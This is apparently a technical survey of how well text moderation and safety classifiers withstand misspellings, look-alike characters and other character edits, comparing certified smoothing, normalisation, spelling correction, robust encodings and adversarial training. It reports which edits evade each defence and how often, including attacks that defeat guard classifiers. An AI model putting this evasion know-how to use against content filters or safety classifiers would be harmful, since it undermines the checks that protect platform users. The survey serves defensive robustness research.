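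CERT-ED splits a message into words at the spaces and deletes each word independently with probability p_del, often 90%. It then joins the remaining words and classifies the result. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. CERT-ED also trains the underlying classifier on texts with deleted words, because a classifier trained only on complete texts would classify such fragments poorly.

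#### Why the edited text gets similar votes

Deletion alone also protects against insertions and substitutions. Suppose someone changes "Visit our casino tonight" to "Visit our cazino tonight". In 90% of the copies of either text, the third word is deleted, which leaves no difference between the two messages. The misspelling can affect the vote only through the other 10%.

The argument works for any set of edits. Imagine making the copies of both texts with the same coin tosses, so that each word the texts share is either kept in both or deleted from both. An inserted word appears only in the edited text, and a removed word appears only in the original. A substitution involves one word in each, and a single toss can decide the fate of both. If there are r edits, the tosses delete all the words involved with probability p_del^r, and the two copies are then identical. The share of votes for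 any label can therefore differ between the two texts by at most

1 − p_del^r

Huang and colleagues derive the same limit in the RS-Del paper with a longer argument, based on the longest sequence of elements that the two inputs share.

Let μ be the winning label's share of the vote and μ′ the runner-up's. In the worst case, the winner loses 1 − p_del^r and the runner-up gains the same amount. The decision is safe as long as the winner stays ahead:

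μ − (1 − p_del^r) > μ′ + (1 − p_del^r)

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊ log((2 + μ′ − μ) / 2) / log p_del ⌋

Dividing by log p_del makes this a logarithm to the base p_del. With p_del = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, the fraction is 0.55 and the logarithm is 5.67, which rounds down to a radius of 5 words. After five edits, the winner still has at least 54% of the vote and the runner-up has at most 46%. After six, the winner could fall to 48% and the runner-up could rise to 52%.

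A unanimous vote (μ = 1, μ′ = 0) raises the radius only to 6 words. The deletion rate limits the radius to 3 words at a rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%, however confident the classifier is. To raise this limit, CERT-ED has to delete more of the message, which makes the fragments harder to classify.

#### Accuracy and radius in practice

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a long text, because the number of possible copies doubles with every word. In their CERT-ED experiments, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the radius. They set the radius low enough that each certificate holds with at least 95% probability. They recorded a radius of zero if the two batches favoured different labels.

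They used RoBERTa as the underlying classifier on five collections, including Spam-assassin (emails), LUN (reliable and unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical and genuine news). The table gives the deletion rate they considered best for each collection. The last column shows the radius that the formula gives for a unanimous vote.

| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius (words) | Highest possible radius |
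|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

On the spam emails, CERT-ED lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and at least half the emails reached the highest possible radius. About 23 words of an average email remain after deletion, which is usually enough to recognise spam. The results were worse for film reviews, where a few words can determine whether a review is positive, and the votes are split when the deletions remove those words.

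The limit set by the deletion rate is even clearer in the malware results, where Huang and colleagues deleted individual bytes from program files. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 bytes, just under the formula's maximum of 138. Accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without deletion, because a file has so many bytes that even half a percent of them can be enough to classify it. At 99.9%, the median radius rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

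A certificate can guarantee far fewer edits than a filter actually withstands, so Huang and colleagues also attacked their text classifiers directly. One attack, DeepWordBug, misspells important words. It reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy to 43.5% on AG-News and 30.0% on IMDB. With CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate, accuracy under attack was 56.9% on AG-News and 49.9% on IMDB. These figures probably overstate robust accuracy, because DeepWordBug is a weak search and the researchers stopped each attack after ten minutes. The time limit favours CERT-ED, because each attempt against it required 100 runs of RoBERTa.

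Many other text certificates cover only substituted words, including *CluCERT* (2025), a more recent method for language models. Inserting a single word takes a message outside such a guarantee, however large the radius.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. Deleting 90% of a 1,000-word email leaves about 100 words, probably more than the classifier needs, while a 20-word message is reduced to two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore make the deletion rate depend on the number of words n:

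deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

Here p_min is the lowest deletion rate allowed, and k is roughly the number of words to keep in a long text. The researchers choose k so that a text of average length gets the same rate as under CERT-ED. With a minimum rate of 90% and an average length of 228 words, k is 22. A 1,000-word email then has a deletion rate of 97.8%, and a unanimous vote guarantees the decision against 31 substituted words instead of 6.

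Insertions and deletions are harder to cover because they change the length of the text, and therefore the deletion rate. The copies of the two texts no longer follow the same probabilities, so the simple formula doesn't apply. The AdaptDel program goes through every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits, and calculates the worst possible vote for each. It increases r until some combination could change the decision.

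Across four collections, AdaptDel and a version that tunes the deletion rate separately for each range of text lengths raised the average radius by more than 50%, while lowering accuracy by up to two percentage points. The increase was largest for long texts. However, the radius was sometimes very small to begin with. On Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorted into five ratings, AdaptDel raised the average radius from 0.75 to 0.99 words, counting misclassified reviews as zero. Its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 58.6% for CERT-ED and 69.3% for RoBERTa without deletion.

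### From word edits to character edits

These text experiments certify changes to words, while the minimum evading distance counts characters. Huang and colleagues note that CERT-ED could delete characters instead, but this would hardly work for short messages. By the formula, certifying even one character edit would require a program to delete at least half the characters on average, even if the vote were unanimous. That could turn "Visit our casino tonight" into "Viturcaintig".

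A word radius does, however, imply a smaller character radius. The conversion below doesn't come from the CERT-ED or AdaptDel papers, but it follows directly from the definitions. Most character edits change one word. An edit that adds or removes a space can change two:

| Character edit | Before | After | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | casino | cazino | 1 |
| Insert a space | casino | cas ino | 2 |
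| Replace a letter with a space | casino | ca ino | 2 |
| Delete a space | our casino | ourcasino | 2 |
| Replace a space with a symbol | our casino | our-casino | 2 |

Splitting "casino" in two counts as one substitution and one insertion, and joining two words counts as one substitution and one deletion. No character edit can do more than this, because a single character is either inside one word or between two neighbouring words. By the triangle inequality, k character edits therefore amount to at most 2k word edits. If a decision is safe against r word edits, it is also safe against

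⌊r / 2⌋ character edits.

The median radii of 2, 6 and 8 words in the CERT-ED experiments thus guarantee 1, 3 and 4 character edits.

The conversion assumes that the filter's decision depends only on the sequence of words. AdaptDel meets this condition because it splits the text at white space and rejoins the remaining words before classifying them. If a filter passed the original spacing to the classifier, an extra space between two words could affect the score without counting as a word edit, and the guarantee would fail.

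Halving the radius allows for the worst case, in which every edit adds or removes a space and affects different words. If only s of the k edits add or remove a space, the k edits amount to at most k + s word edits. Ordinary misspellings leave the spaces alone, so a radius of 6 words covers any six misspellings. It even covers replacing every letter in six words, since each replaced word counts as one word edit.

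#### Comparing the two kinds of certificate

The conversion allows a comparison of CERT-ED with LipsLev on AG-News. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran CERT-ED on this collection and reported the share of items both correctly classified and certified. That share was 91.0% with no edits, 84.7% with one word edit, 75.2% with two, 60.3% with three, 38.2% with four and 14.5% with five. The figures for two and four word edits apply to one and two character edits, respectively.

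| Character edits allowed | Proved by LipsLev | Proved by CERT-ED, after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 74.80% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 38.80% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 13.93% | 38.2% |

CERT-ED gives much higher guarantees, even though the conversion halves its radius. Much of the difference comes from the classifiers, since CERT-ED can use RoBERTa and LipsLev can't. LipsLev's guarantee is certain and takes one run of a small network, while CERT-ED's has a small chance of being wrong and takes thousands of runs of a much larger model for each message.

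Zargarbashi and colleagues try to reduce that computation with a method called ProxC. It runs the slow certificate on a few hundred sample texts in advance and uses the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new text, it makes a single altered copy and accepts the decision as robust if the classifier's confidence on that copy is above the threshold. The label still comes from a vote, but a much smaller one. In the image experiments, the total fell from 2,000 classifier runs to 51.

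ProxC's guarantee is weaker because it only limits how often, on average over all inputs, the program approves a decision that an edit has changed. The limit in these experiments was 5%, so if fewer than 5% of a platform's messages are unwanted, the program could approve wrong decisions on all of them and still meet the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can be higher for rare classes. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can alter messages but can't influence which messages arrive, whereas people trying to evade a filter choose what to write.

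On AG-News, ProxC's certificate covered only inserted words, so it does not apply to a misspelled word, which is a substitution. Even for insertions, ProxC correctly classified and certified 66.3% of items against one inserted word and 23.5% against three, well below the corresponding figures for CERT-ED.

### What this means for moderation filters

None of the experiments with LipsLev, RS-Del, CERT-ED, AdaptDel or ProxC used a safety-moderation dataset. The closest datasets covered spam, unreliable news and malware. The results may not carry over to moderation, where messages are often much shorter than emails or news articles.

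Tweets in the cyberbullying study by Juarez and colleagues average 13 words. At a deletion rate of 90%, about a quarter of the copies of a 13-word message contain no words (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The filter would presumably allow an empty message, so it can block at most about 75% of the copies. The radius is then at most 2 words, or one character edit, even if the filter blocks every copy that has any words left.

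A message that is unwanted because of a single word is harder still. At a 90% deletion rate, "casino" survives in only one copy in ten, so a majority vote would allow "Visit our casino tonight" even with no misspelling. The filter would block the message only at a deletion rate below 50%, where the certified radius is zero. This is partly because edits are counted in words, so a certificate for one edit would also have to cover replacing "casino" with "museum", which makes the message harmless.

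The filter doesn't have to use a simple majority, however. In their malware detector, Huang and colleagues allow a different threshold for each class, because attackers want malicious files to pass as harmless and have little reason to attempt the reverse. The same is true of most people who try to evade a moderation filter. Suppose the filter blocks a message when at least a share ν of the copies vote to block, and the actual share is μ. The certified radius of a blocked message is then

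r = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del ⌋

At a deletion rate of 90%, if 95% of copies vote to block, lowering the threshold ν from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the radius from 5 words to 13. In the malware experiments, adjusting the thresholds raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy, compared with a median of 137 bytes for all files under a simple majority. A moderation filter might lose accuracy, because every harmless message for which between 20% and 50% of copies vote to block would become a false positive. Only a test on the platform's own messages can show how many there are.

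## Correcting the text first, or training on misspelled text

Deletion smoothing runs the filter on copies of the uncorrected message, each with parts deleted, and takes a vote of the results. Developers more often clean up the message before classifying it, or train the classifier to handle misspellings.

Clean-up works by turning several spellings into one. If N is the clean-up program and F the classifier, the decision on a text x′ is F(N(x′)). Whenever N(x′) = N(x), the edits between x and x′ have no effect on the decision. This removes many evading texts, but it raises the minimum evading distance only if it removes every evading text at the current minimum. For example, if a program strips accents before the casino keyword filter runs, the filter blocks "cásino" but still allows "cazino", so the distance is still 1.

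Merging spellings also loses information. In Polish, "sąd" means "court" and "sad" means "orchard". Once the program strips the accents, a classifier can tell the two apart only from context.

### Normalising characters and spacing

Normalisation converts different encodings of the same text to a standard form. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode recognises two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look the same, like the two encodings of "é". Compatible characters share a meaning but may look different, like ordinary and extra-wide letters. A standard procedure called NFKC merges both kinds of equivalent characters, but not homoglyphs, which are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".

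*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text and found that inserting look-alike characters fooled it 41% of the time. Normalizing the text with NFKC left the rate at 41%, while replacing the look-alikes using a conversion table reduced it to 2%. The detector was poor, since it flagged 76.3% of human-written abstracts at its default threshold, but the comparison between the two clean-up methods still holds.

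*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cleaned text by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alikes from a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC normalization. This restored 97% of texts containing invisible characters byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original. Invisible characters had raised one detector's false positive rate to 98.5%, and the cleaning brought it back to 1.0%.

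In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) describe a larger set of rules developed at Meta. Their program replaces look-alike characters and decorative fonts, and restores listed words in which punctuation stands in for letters. If a word contains too many punctuation marks and doesn't look like a web address, the program removes the marks and joins the pieces. The table shows how a hate-speech classifier scored with and without the program. The classifier's training data already included examples that people had written to fool earlier versions.

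| Alteration | Score without clean-up | Score with clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Punctuation inside words | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Typos | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The correction program does not reduce the filter's performance on unaltered text, and it almost completely reverses changes that have a single obvious original. It recovers only a small part of the performance lost to inserted punctuation and none of the performance lost to typos.

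Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to try to get around the program, and gave them its code halfway through the session. On the 98 texts the specialists produced, the average score of five classifiers was 39.5 without the program and 41.3 with it. This gain of 1.8 points is very small, though Bitton and colleagues consider it sufficient against people who adapt. They explain that many of the texts contained typos and other changes that the program doesn't cover.

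Removing punctuation can also change what a text refers to. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written commands, gives the example of "drawer-2" becoming "drawer2", which may no longer match the drawer's label.

Keeping the original text can limit the damage from correction. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the normalised text, and logging what the program changed. A filter could also block a message if it would block either version. A text would then have to pass both checks to evade the filter, so the minimum evading distance would be at least the larger of the two separate distances. However, the false positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates.

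### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector takes a misspelled message and outputs its best guess at the intended words. Pruthi and colleagues built one that can run before any classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. A small neural network then predicts the intended word from this representation and the rest of the sentence.

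Ignoring the order of a word's inner letters removes the effect of any swap among them. It also makes "casual" and "causal" identical, so only the context can separate them. Ignoring the order of all the letters would make many more words identical. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) found that 312,790 of the 466,551 words in a list have exactly the same letters as at least one other word.

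Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling words outside their corrector's 10,000-word vocabulary. The table shows the results on film reviews with BERT as the classifier. "Distinct outputs", which they call sensitivity, is the number of different texts the classifier receives per 100 possible misspellings of a word.

| Unrecognised words | Words wrongly restored | Distinct outputs | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst 1 edit | Accuracy, 2 edits |
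|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Passed on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Sent to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version of the corrector that restores the fewest words correctly is the most robust. It replaces every unknown word with "a", which leaves someone looking for a damaging edit the fewest different inputs to try. But it also replaces correctly spelled names. On 200 examples from another task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%.

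Replacing unrecognised words with "a" is riskier for a moderation filter than the film-review results suggest. If the corrector fails to recognise "cazino", the classifier receives "Visit our a tonight", without the word that should have caused the block.

#### Choosing a correction from context

*Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a different corrector, developed for abuse and spam filters. For each word that isn't in its vocabulary, the corrector finds the known words at the smallest Damerau–Levenshtein distance. For "casin" these could include "casino", "casing", "casein", "cabin" and "basin", all one edit away. It then chooses the candidate whose embedding best fits the embeddings of up to four words on either side, giving more weight to the nearest ones.

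In tests with artificial misspellings, this corrector restored 84.0% of altered words in online comments and 78.6% in spam emails. The best of three existing spelling checkers restored 71.3% and 63.9%. The misspellings had lowered a simple spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 72%, and correction reversed much of that drop.

The benefit was much smaller with real misspellings. On 571 tweets that contained them, the corrector raised a hate-speech classifier's average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.727 to 0.737. It improved detection of racist tweets but slightly worsened detection of sexist ones, partly because it changed abbreviations, for example turning "nsw" (New South Wales) into "new".

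Such a corrector also leaves any word in its vocabulary unchanged, so it would not correct "Visit our casing tonight". *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) makes the same point about "duck", which is sometimes a bird and sometimes a disguised swear word. The paper's corrector uses context to check every word, including those in the dictionary.

### Giving similar spellings the same code

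A corrector has to pick the intended word, and each error gives the classifier the wrong word. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) avoid having to pick by assigning the same code to words that are easily confused. The classifier takes only these codes as input, both in training and in use.

They illustrate the idea with "aunt", "at", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Each of these shares a possible one-edit typo with the next:

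| Pair | Shared typo |
|---|---|
| aunt, at | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

If every typo must have the same code as the word it came from, all five words must share one code, and the classifier can't tell "aunt" from "abrupt", although they are three edits apart. Giving each word its own code lets the classifier tell them apart, but one edit may then change the code. Jones and colleagues call these competing aims stability and fidelity.

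Their compromise separates "at" from "about". Only "abet", a rare word, then has typos that can receive more than one code. But "aunt" still shares a code with "at", and "abrupt" with "about". Since each code is the most common word in its group, a classifier with this five-word vocabulary would receive "My aunt was abrupt" as "My at was about". No single typo inside "aunt" or "abrupt" would change this input, but even without typos the input would not mention an aunt.

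The full system groups the 100,000 most common English words. Its main advantage is that a program can check the worst case exactly. Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word, within certain limits, which gives a film review about 10⁹⁷ possible versions on average. After encoding, 66% of the reviews had only one version left. For the others, the program could usually run the classifier on every remaining version.

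The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks, with BERT as the classifier in each case.

| Defence | Unaltered | Worst edits found by search | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Against the encodings, the search missed a few damaging edits that the exact check found.

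Under attack, the encodings make more than twice as much difference as the corrector, but they lower accuracy on unaltered text by 10 points. A platform where few people misspell on purpose would make more errors with the encodings than without them.

### Edits outside the assumed limits

Both the corrector and the encodings are built on the assumption that people alter words only in certain ways, which comes from research on which misspellings remain easy to read. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested edits outside these limits by running their search program, Charmer, on film reviews. The table gives the share of correctly classified reviews whose label changed after Charmer's edits.

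| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | Success within the limits | Success without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 96.65% | 100% |
| Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 88.53% | 70.34% | 100% |
| Robust encodings | 83.94% | 0.96% | 100% |

Removing one limit on edits while keeping the others raised Charmer's success rate against the encodings from 0.96% to 98.09%. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from about 83% to less than 2%. The exact check by Jones and colleagues was correct, but it covered only the edits they had allowed.

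The corrector may help an attacker who ignores the limits. Charmer needed an average of 1.47 edits to change a label without the corrector and only 1.28 with it, probably because the corrector sometimes replaces or discards a whole word over one unexpected character.

A defence's success rate therefore means little without the list of edits it was tested on. The minimum evading distance, as defined at the start, allows any insertion, deletion or substitution, so only results from tests that did not restrict the edits apply directly to it. An approximate keyword filter that searches raw text has an advantage because it guarantees that evasion takes at least t + 1 edits per keyword occurrence, whichever characters or positions are edited.

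### Embeddings that follow spelling

A less drastic approach lets the embedding change gradually as the spelling changes. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) replaces BERT's tokeniser with a network that reads single characters and learns to predict where the tokens of the correctly spelled text would end and what their embeddings would be. BERT itself stays the same. Unlike a corrector, which must output one word, the network can give an ambiguous misspelling an embedding between those of two candidate words.

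Jezabek and Singh compared it with robust encodings on 500 film reviews, first allowing only the kinds of edit the encodings were designed for, then allowing one more.

| Defence | Unaltered | Expected edits | One more kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| Robust encodings | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| MockingBERT | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

The encodings did worse than no defence against the additional kind of edit. MockingBERT's accuracy hardly changed, but its training had included that kind of edit, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a kind it wasn't trained on. The attack's search was limited to ten words per text and four attempts per word, so the accuracies under attack are probably too high.

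#### Meta's Continuous Word2Vec

Bhalerao and colleagues developed a complete pipeline for Facebook posts. Two sets of rules first remove characters that alternate with the letters of a word, as in "t-e-x-t", and replace look-alike characters. The program then compares each word with a few hundred reference words, each time dividing the length of the shorter word by the Levenshtein distance between the two. If "cosine" is a reference word, "casino" scores 6/2 = 3 and "cazino" scores 6/3 = 2. These scores form the word's spelling vector, which a small neural network converts to an embedding that also reflects the contexts in which similar words occur. The method is called Continuous Word2Vec, after Word2Vec, an earlier method that gives each word its own unrelated code.

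Here too, similar spellings can merge. Bhalerao and colleagues expect that "probable" and "provable" will often have the same spelling vector.

They tested the pipeline on "engagement bait", posts that ask for likes or comments, and altered every word longer than two letters in one of ten ways. The table compares the pipeline with BERT and FastText, which builds embeddings from short runs of letters. The figures are AUC, where 0.5 means guessing at random.

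| Method | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec, with rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT, with rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, with rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| FastText trained partly on altered posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText trained partly on altered posts, with rules | 0.787 | 0.750 |

Continuous Word2Vec's performance drops the least when posts are altered, but FastText with the same rules performs better on both altered and unaltered posts. The simple rules account for most of the improvement, and they don't harm performance on unaltered posts. However, this test is easy for the rules, because they were written to reverse five of the ten alterations.

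### Training on misspelled text

The remaining defence changes the classifier instead of the message. In data augmentation, developers add randomly misspelled copies of the training texts. In adversarial training, they search for edits that fool the current version of the classifier, train it on the edited texts, and repeat.

Early results from training on misspelled text were discouraging. Pruthi and colleagues found that after the most damaging single edit, BERT's accuracy was 45.8% with ordinary training, 41.0% with augmentation and 47.0% with adversarial training. The retrained models handled the misspellings in their training data but not misspellings of other words.

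Kurita and colleagues had more success with comments from Wikipedia. They scrambled or otherwise altered words associated with abuse, and added harmless text to dilute them. A BERT classifier caught 91.4% of toxic comments before these changes and 60.4% after. When it was trained on similarly altered comments, it caught 76.5% of the altered toxic comments and 90.4% of the unaltered ones. But the training alterations used the same word list as the test, and someone trying to evade a filter can use different words.

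Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer for adversarial training, searching at each step for the most damaging single edit to each film review. They compared this with ordinary training and with adversarial training against TextGrad, a program that replaces words or parts of words.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Success of 1 character edit | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
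| Against Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Adversarial training against Charmer cut the success rate of single edits by more than two-thirds and lowered accuracy by about five points. The classifier got about 69% of reviews right after the worst edit found, up from 33%, counting reviews it misclassified without any edit as errors. These results don't depend on limits like those assumed for the corrector and the encodings, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than correction.

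The training didn't protect against replaced words, and training against replaced words made character edits slightly more successful. For most reviews, the smallest damaging change is now probably at least two edits, but the published test covered only single edits, so the results don't show how much larger it is.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used BERT. Among the newer models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, typos were the only alteration whose effect differed greatly from model to model. Removing punctuation, converting to lower case and swapping adjacent words all did less harm than typos, so normalising capitals and punctuation would probably help such models little.

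The benefit of normalising text before classification can depend on whether the training text was normalised too. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on a collection that includes deliberately altered copies, and tried normalising the texts before training, before classification, both or neither. The best combination was to train on raw text and normalise only before classification. Normalising before classification improved results by 11.9 to 15.0 points if the training texts were also normalised, but by only 1.1 to 2.8 points if they were not. Training on raw text gave better results in every comparison, by 2.1 to 18.1 points, because normalising the training texts removes the altered examples from which the detector could learn.

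In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) applied both defences to a safety classifier for Polish. They added typos, look-alike characters, altered accents and digits in place of letters during training. A separate program that reverses disguised spellings before classification raised the average F1 on altered texts by 6.9 points and cut the number of changed decisions by two-thirds, without retraining.

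The effect of the noisy training itself is less clear. In early runs with three language models, it raised the average F1 on a separate set of harmful requests for two models (from 0.601 to 0.611 and from 0.158 to 0.211) and lowered it for the third (from 0.282 to 0.269). Those requests are unusual mainly in their phrasing, so the results are weak evidence about misspelling, but they show that training on noise can help or harm performance on other kinds of input.

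Górski and colleagues also found that misspelled test sets can end up in training data. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish guard models, includes a version of its 900 test texts with typos, scanning errors and altered accents. The Baszta training data included texts from both versions, and an audit found that it contained 899 of the 900 original test texts, so the team stopped using the benchmark as a test. Any developer who trains on public collections of misspelled text needs to check for the same overlap.

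Training on misspelled text does not fully restore detection, even when the kinds of error in training and use match. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe that David and colleagues retrained on misspelled messages detected between 93.8% and 98.0% of malicious messages, depending on the kind of error.

These newer experiments all use alterations prepared in advance, so they don't show how far clean-up or training raises the minimum evading distance.

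## Meaning, readability and effort, which a count of edits leaves out

Even if a tester knows the exact minimum evading distance of every blocked message, those distances count only changes of spelling. They don't measure how much an edit alters the meaning of a message, how hard it makes the message to read, or how much work it takes to find the edit.

### Spelling and meaning

One edit turns "now" into "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "Begin" and "start" mean almost the same thing but have no letters in common, so turning one into the other takes five edits, the maximum for two five-letter words. A paraphrase of a whole message can change almost every character without changing the meaning.

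Ismailov and Asanova (*Small Edits, Big Consequences*, 2025) tested how six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handle large changes to a programming problem that hardly matter and small ones that do. They altered 50 problems from the practice site LeetCode and ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems. When they deleted most of the text, 85% of the programs still passed, close to the rate for the full text. They also swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min", which takes two edits. A program that follows the new instruction should normally fail the old tests, but 46% still passed.

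The paper reports deleting 90% of the text, but its procedure removes 10% of the remaining text in each of ten steps, which would delete only about 65%. The descriptive name of the function the models had to write also helped them. Without it, the pass rate after deletion fell to 65%. A count of edits would still rank deleting most of the text as a far larger change than the swap that reversed the task.

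Huang and colleagues, who developed AdaptDel, acknowledge this problem when they call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate for attacks that preserve semantic similarity". In other words, it stands in for difference in meaning, which nobody can yet calculate reliably.

The minimum evading distance already excludes edits that change the meaning, which answers half of this objection. But a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still be many edits away. If a filter allows a paraphrase 30 edits away, a test limited to five edits will never find it, so developers have to test rewording separately.

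In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative. They labeled 89% of the original texts correctly, but only 72% of those that nine attack programs had altered to fool a classifier. For two of the programs, they did little better than guessing. A tester who counts such texts as evasions will record edit distances that are too small.

Those programs replaced whole words, but misspelling can cause the same problem in short words. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, give the example of "man" changed to "ban". Someone who sees only "ban" will find it legible, even though it is no longer the original word. For this reason, they left words of fewer than four letters out of their experiment. Anyone judging whether an altered message keeps its meaning should therefore see the original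 too.

### The usable window

An altered message is useful to its sender only if the filter misses it and the reader can still understand it. The usable window is the range of edit counts at which both happen.

If one kind of alteration is applied more and more heavily to a single message, the filter may miss the message from a edits onwards, while a reader can follow it up to b edits. The usable window, in which the message gets past the filter and is still readable, runs from a to b edits and is empty if b is smaller than a. For example, if the filter fails at 3 edits and the reader can follow the message up to 8, the window is 3 to 8. A better filter that fails only at 6 edits narrows it to 6 to 8. If the reader can follow the message only up to 2 edits, the window is empty with either filter.

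If the sender may use any kind of edit, the lower end of the window is the minimum evading distance, with this reader judging the meaning. The upper end is then less informative, because a sender can repeat letters any number of times and the message will still be readable.

Over many messages, a tester can measure the share M that the filter misses and the share U that the reader follows at a given level of alteration. The share that is both missed and understood lies between

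max(0, M + U − 1)  and  min(M, U)

Suppose a filter misses 30% of a set of altered messages and a reader understands 80% of the set. The share that both gets past the filter and remains understandable can be anything from 10% to 30%. It is 10% if every message that confuses the reader also gets past the filter, and 30% if the reader understands every message the filter misses. To find the actual share, the tester has to give the filter and the reader the same altered messages. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for moderation systems, counts only evasions that remain readable.

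### How well people read altered text

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested a widely shared internet claim that scrambled letters hardly affect reading. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences, and swapped two neighbouring letters in about 40% of the words. The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell by 11% when the swaps were inside the words, 26% at the end and 36% at the start. They answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said they had not understood a few of the words.

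Rayner and colleagues also cite a 1975 experiment in which other letters replaced the original ones. The table combines both sets of results, with the 2006 speeds converted to reading times.

| Spelling of "problem" | Change | Edits | Reading time (normal text = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probelm | inner letters swapped | 2 | 1.12 |
| problme | last letters swapped | 2 | 1.35 |
| rpoblem | first letters swapped | 2 | 1.56 |
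| pncblem | inner letters replaced by similar ones | 2 | 2 |
| qroblem | first letter replaced by a similar one | 1 | 2.5 |
| prkylem | inner letters replaced by dissimilar ones | 2 | 3 |
| fyoblem | first letters replaced by dissimilar ones | 2 | 4 |

Six of the seven spellings are two edits from "problem", but they add anywhere from 12% to 300% to reading time. The only one-edit spelling slows readers more than four of the others. Some of the gap between swaps and replacements may come from differences between the experiments, since Rayner and colleagues don't give the share of words altered in the 1975 experiment.

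In a later experiment, *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) showed people road signs in a driving simulation and asked whether each sign had a real word on it. People found "Hihgway", which swaps two letters of "Highway", harder to reject than "Hifpway", which replaces them, although both are two edits from the original. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that readers often don't notice swapped inner letters.

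Swaps may be easy to read partly because they rarely produce another word. Sperduti (2025) found in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that relatively few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored. Those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in such different contexts that a reader can easily tell which is meant.

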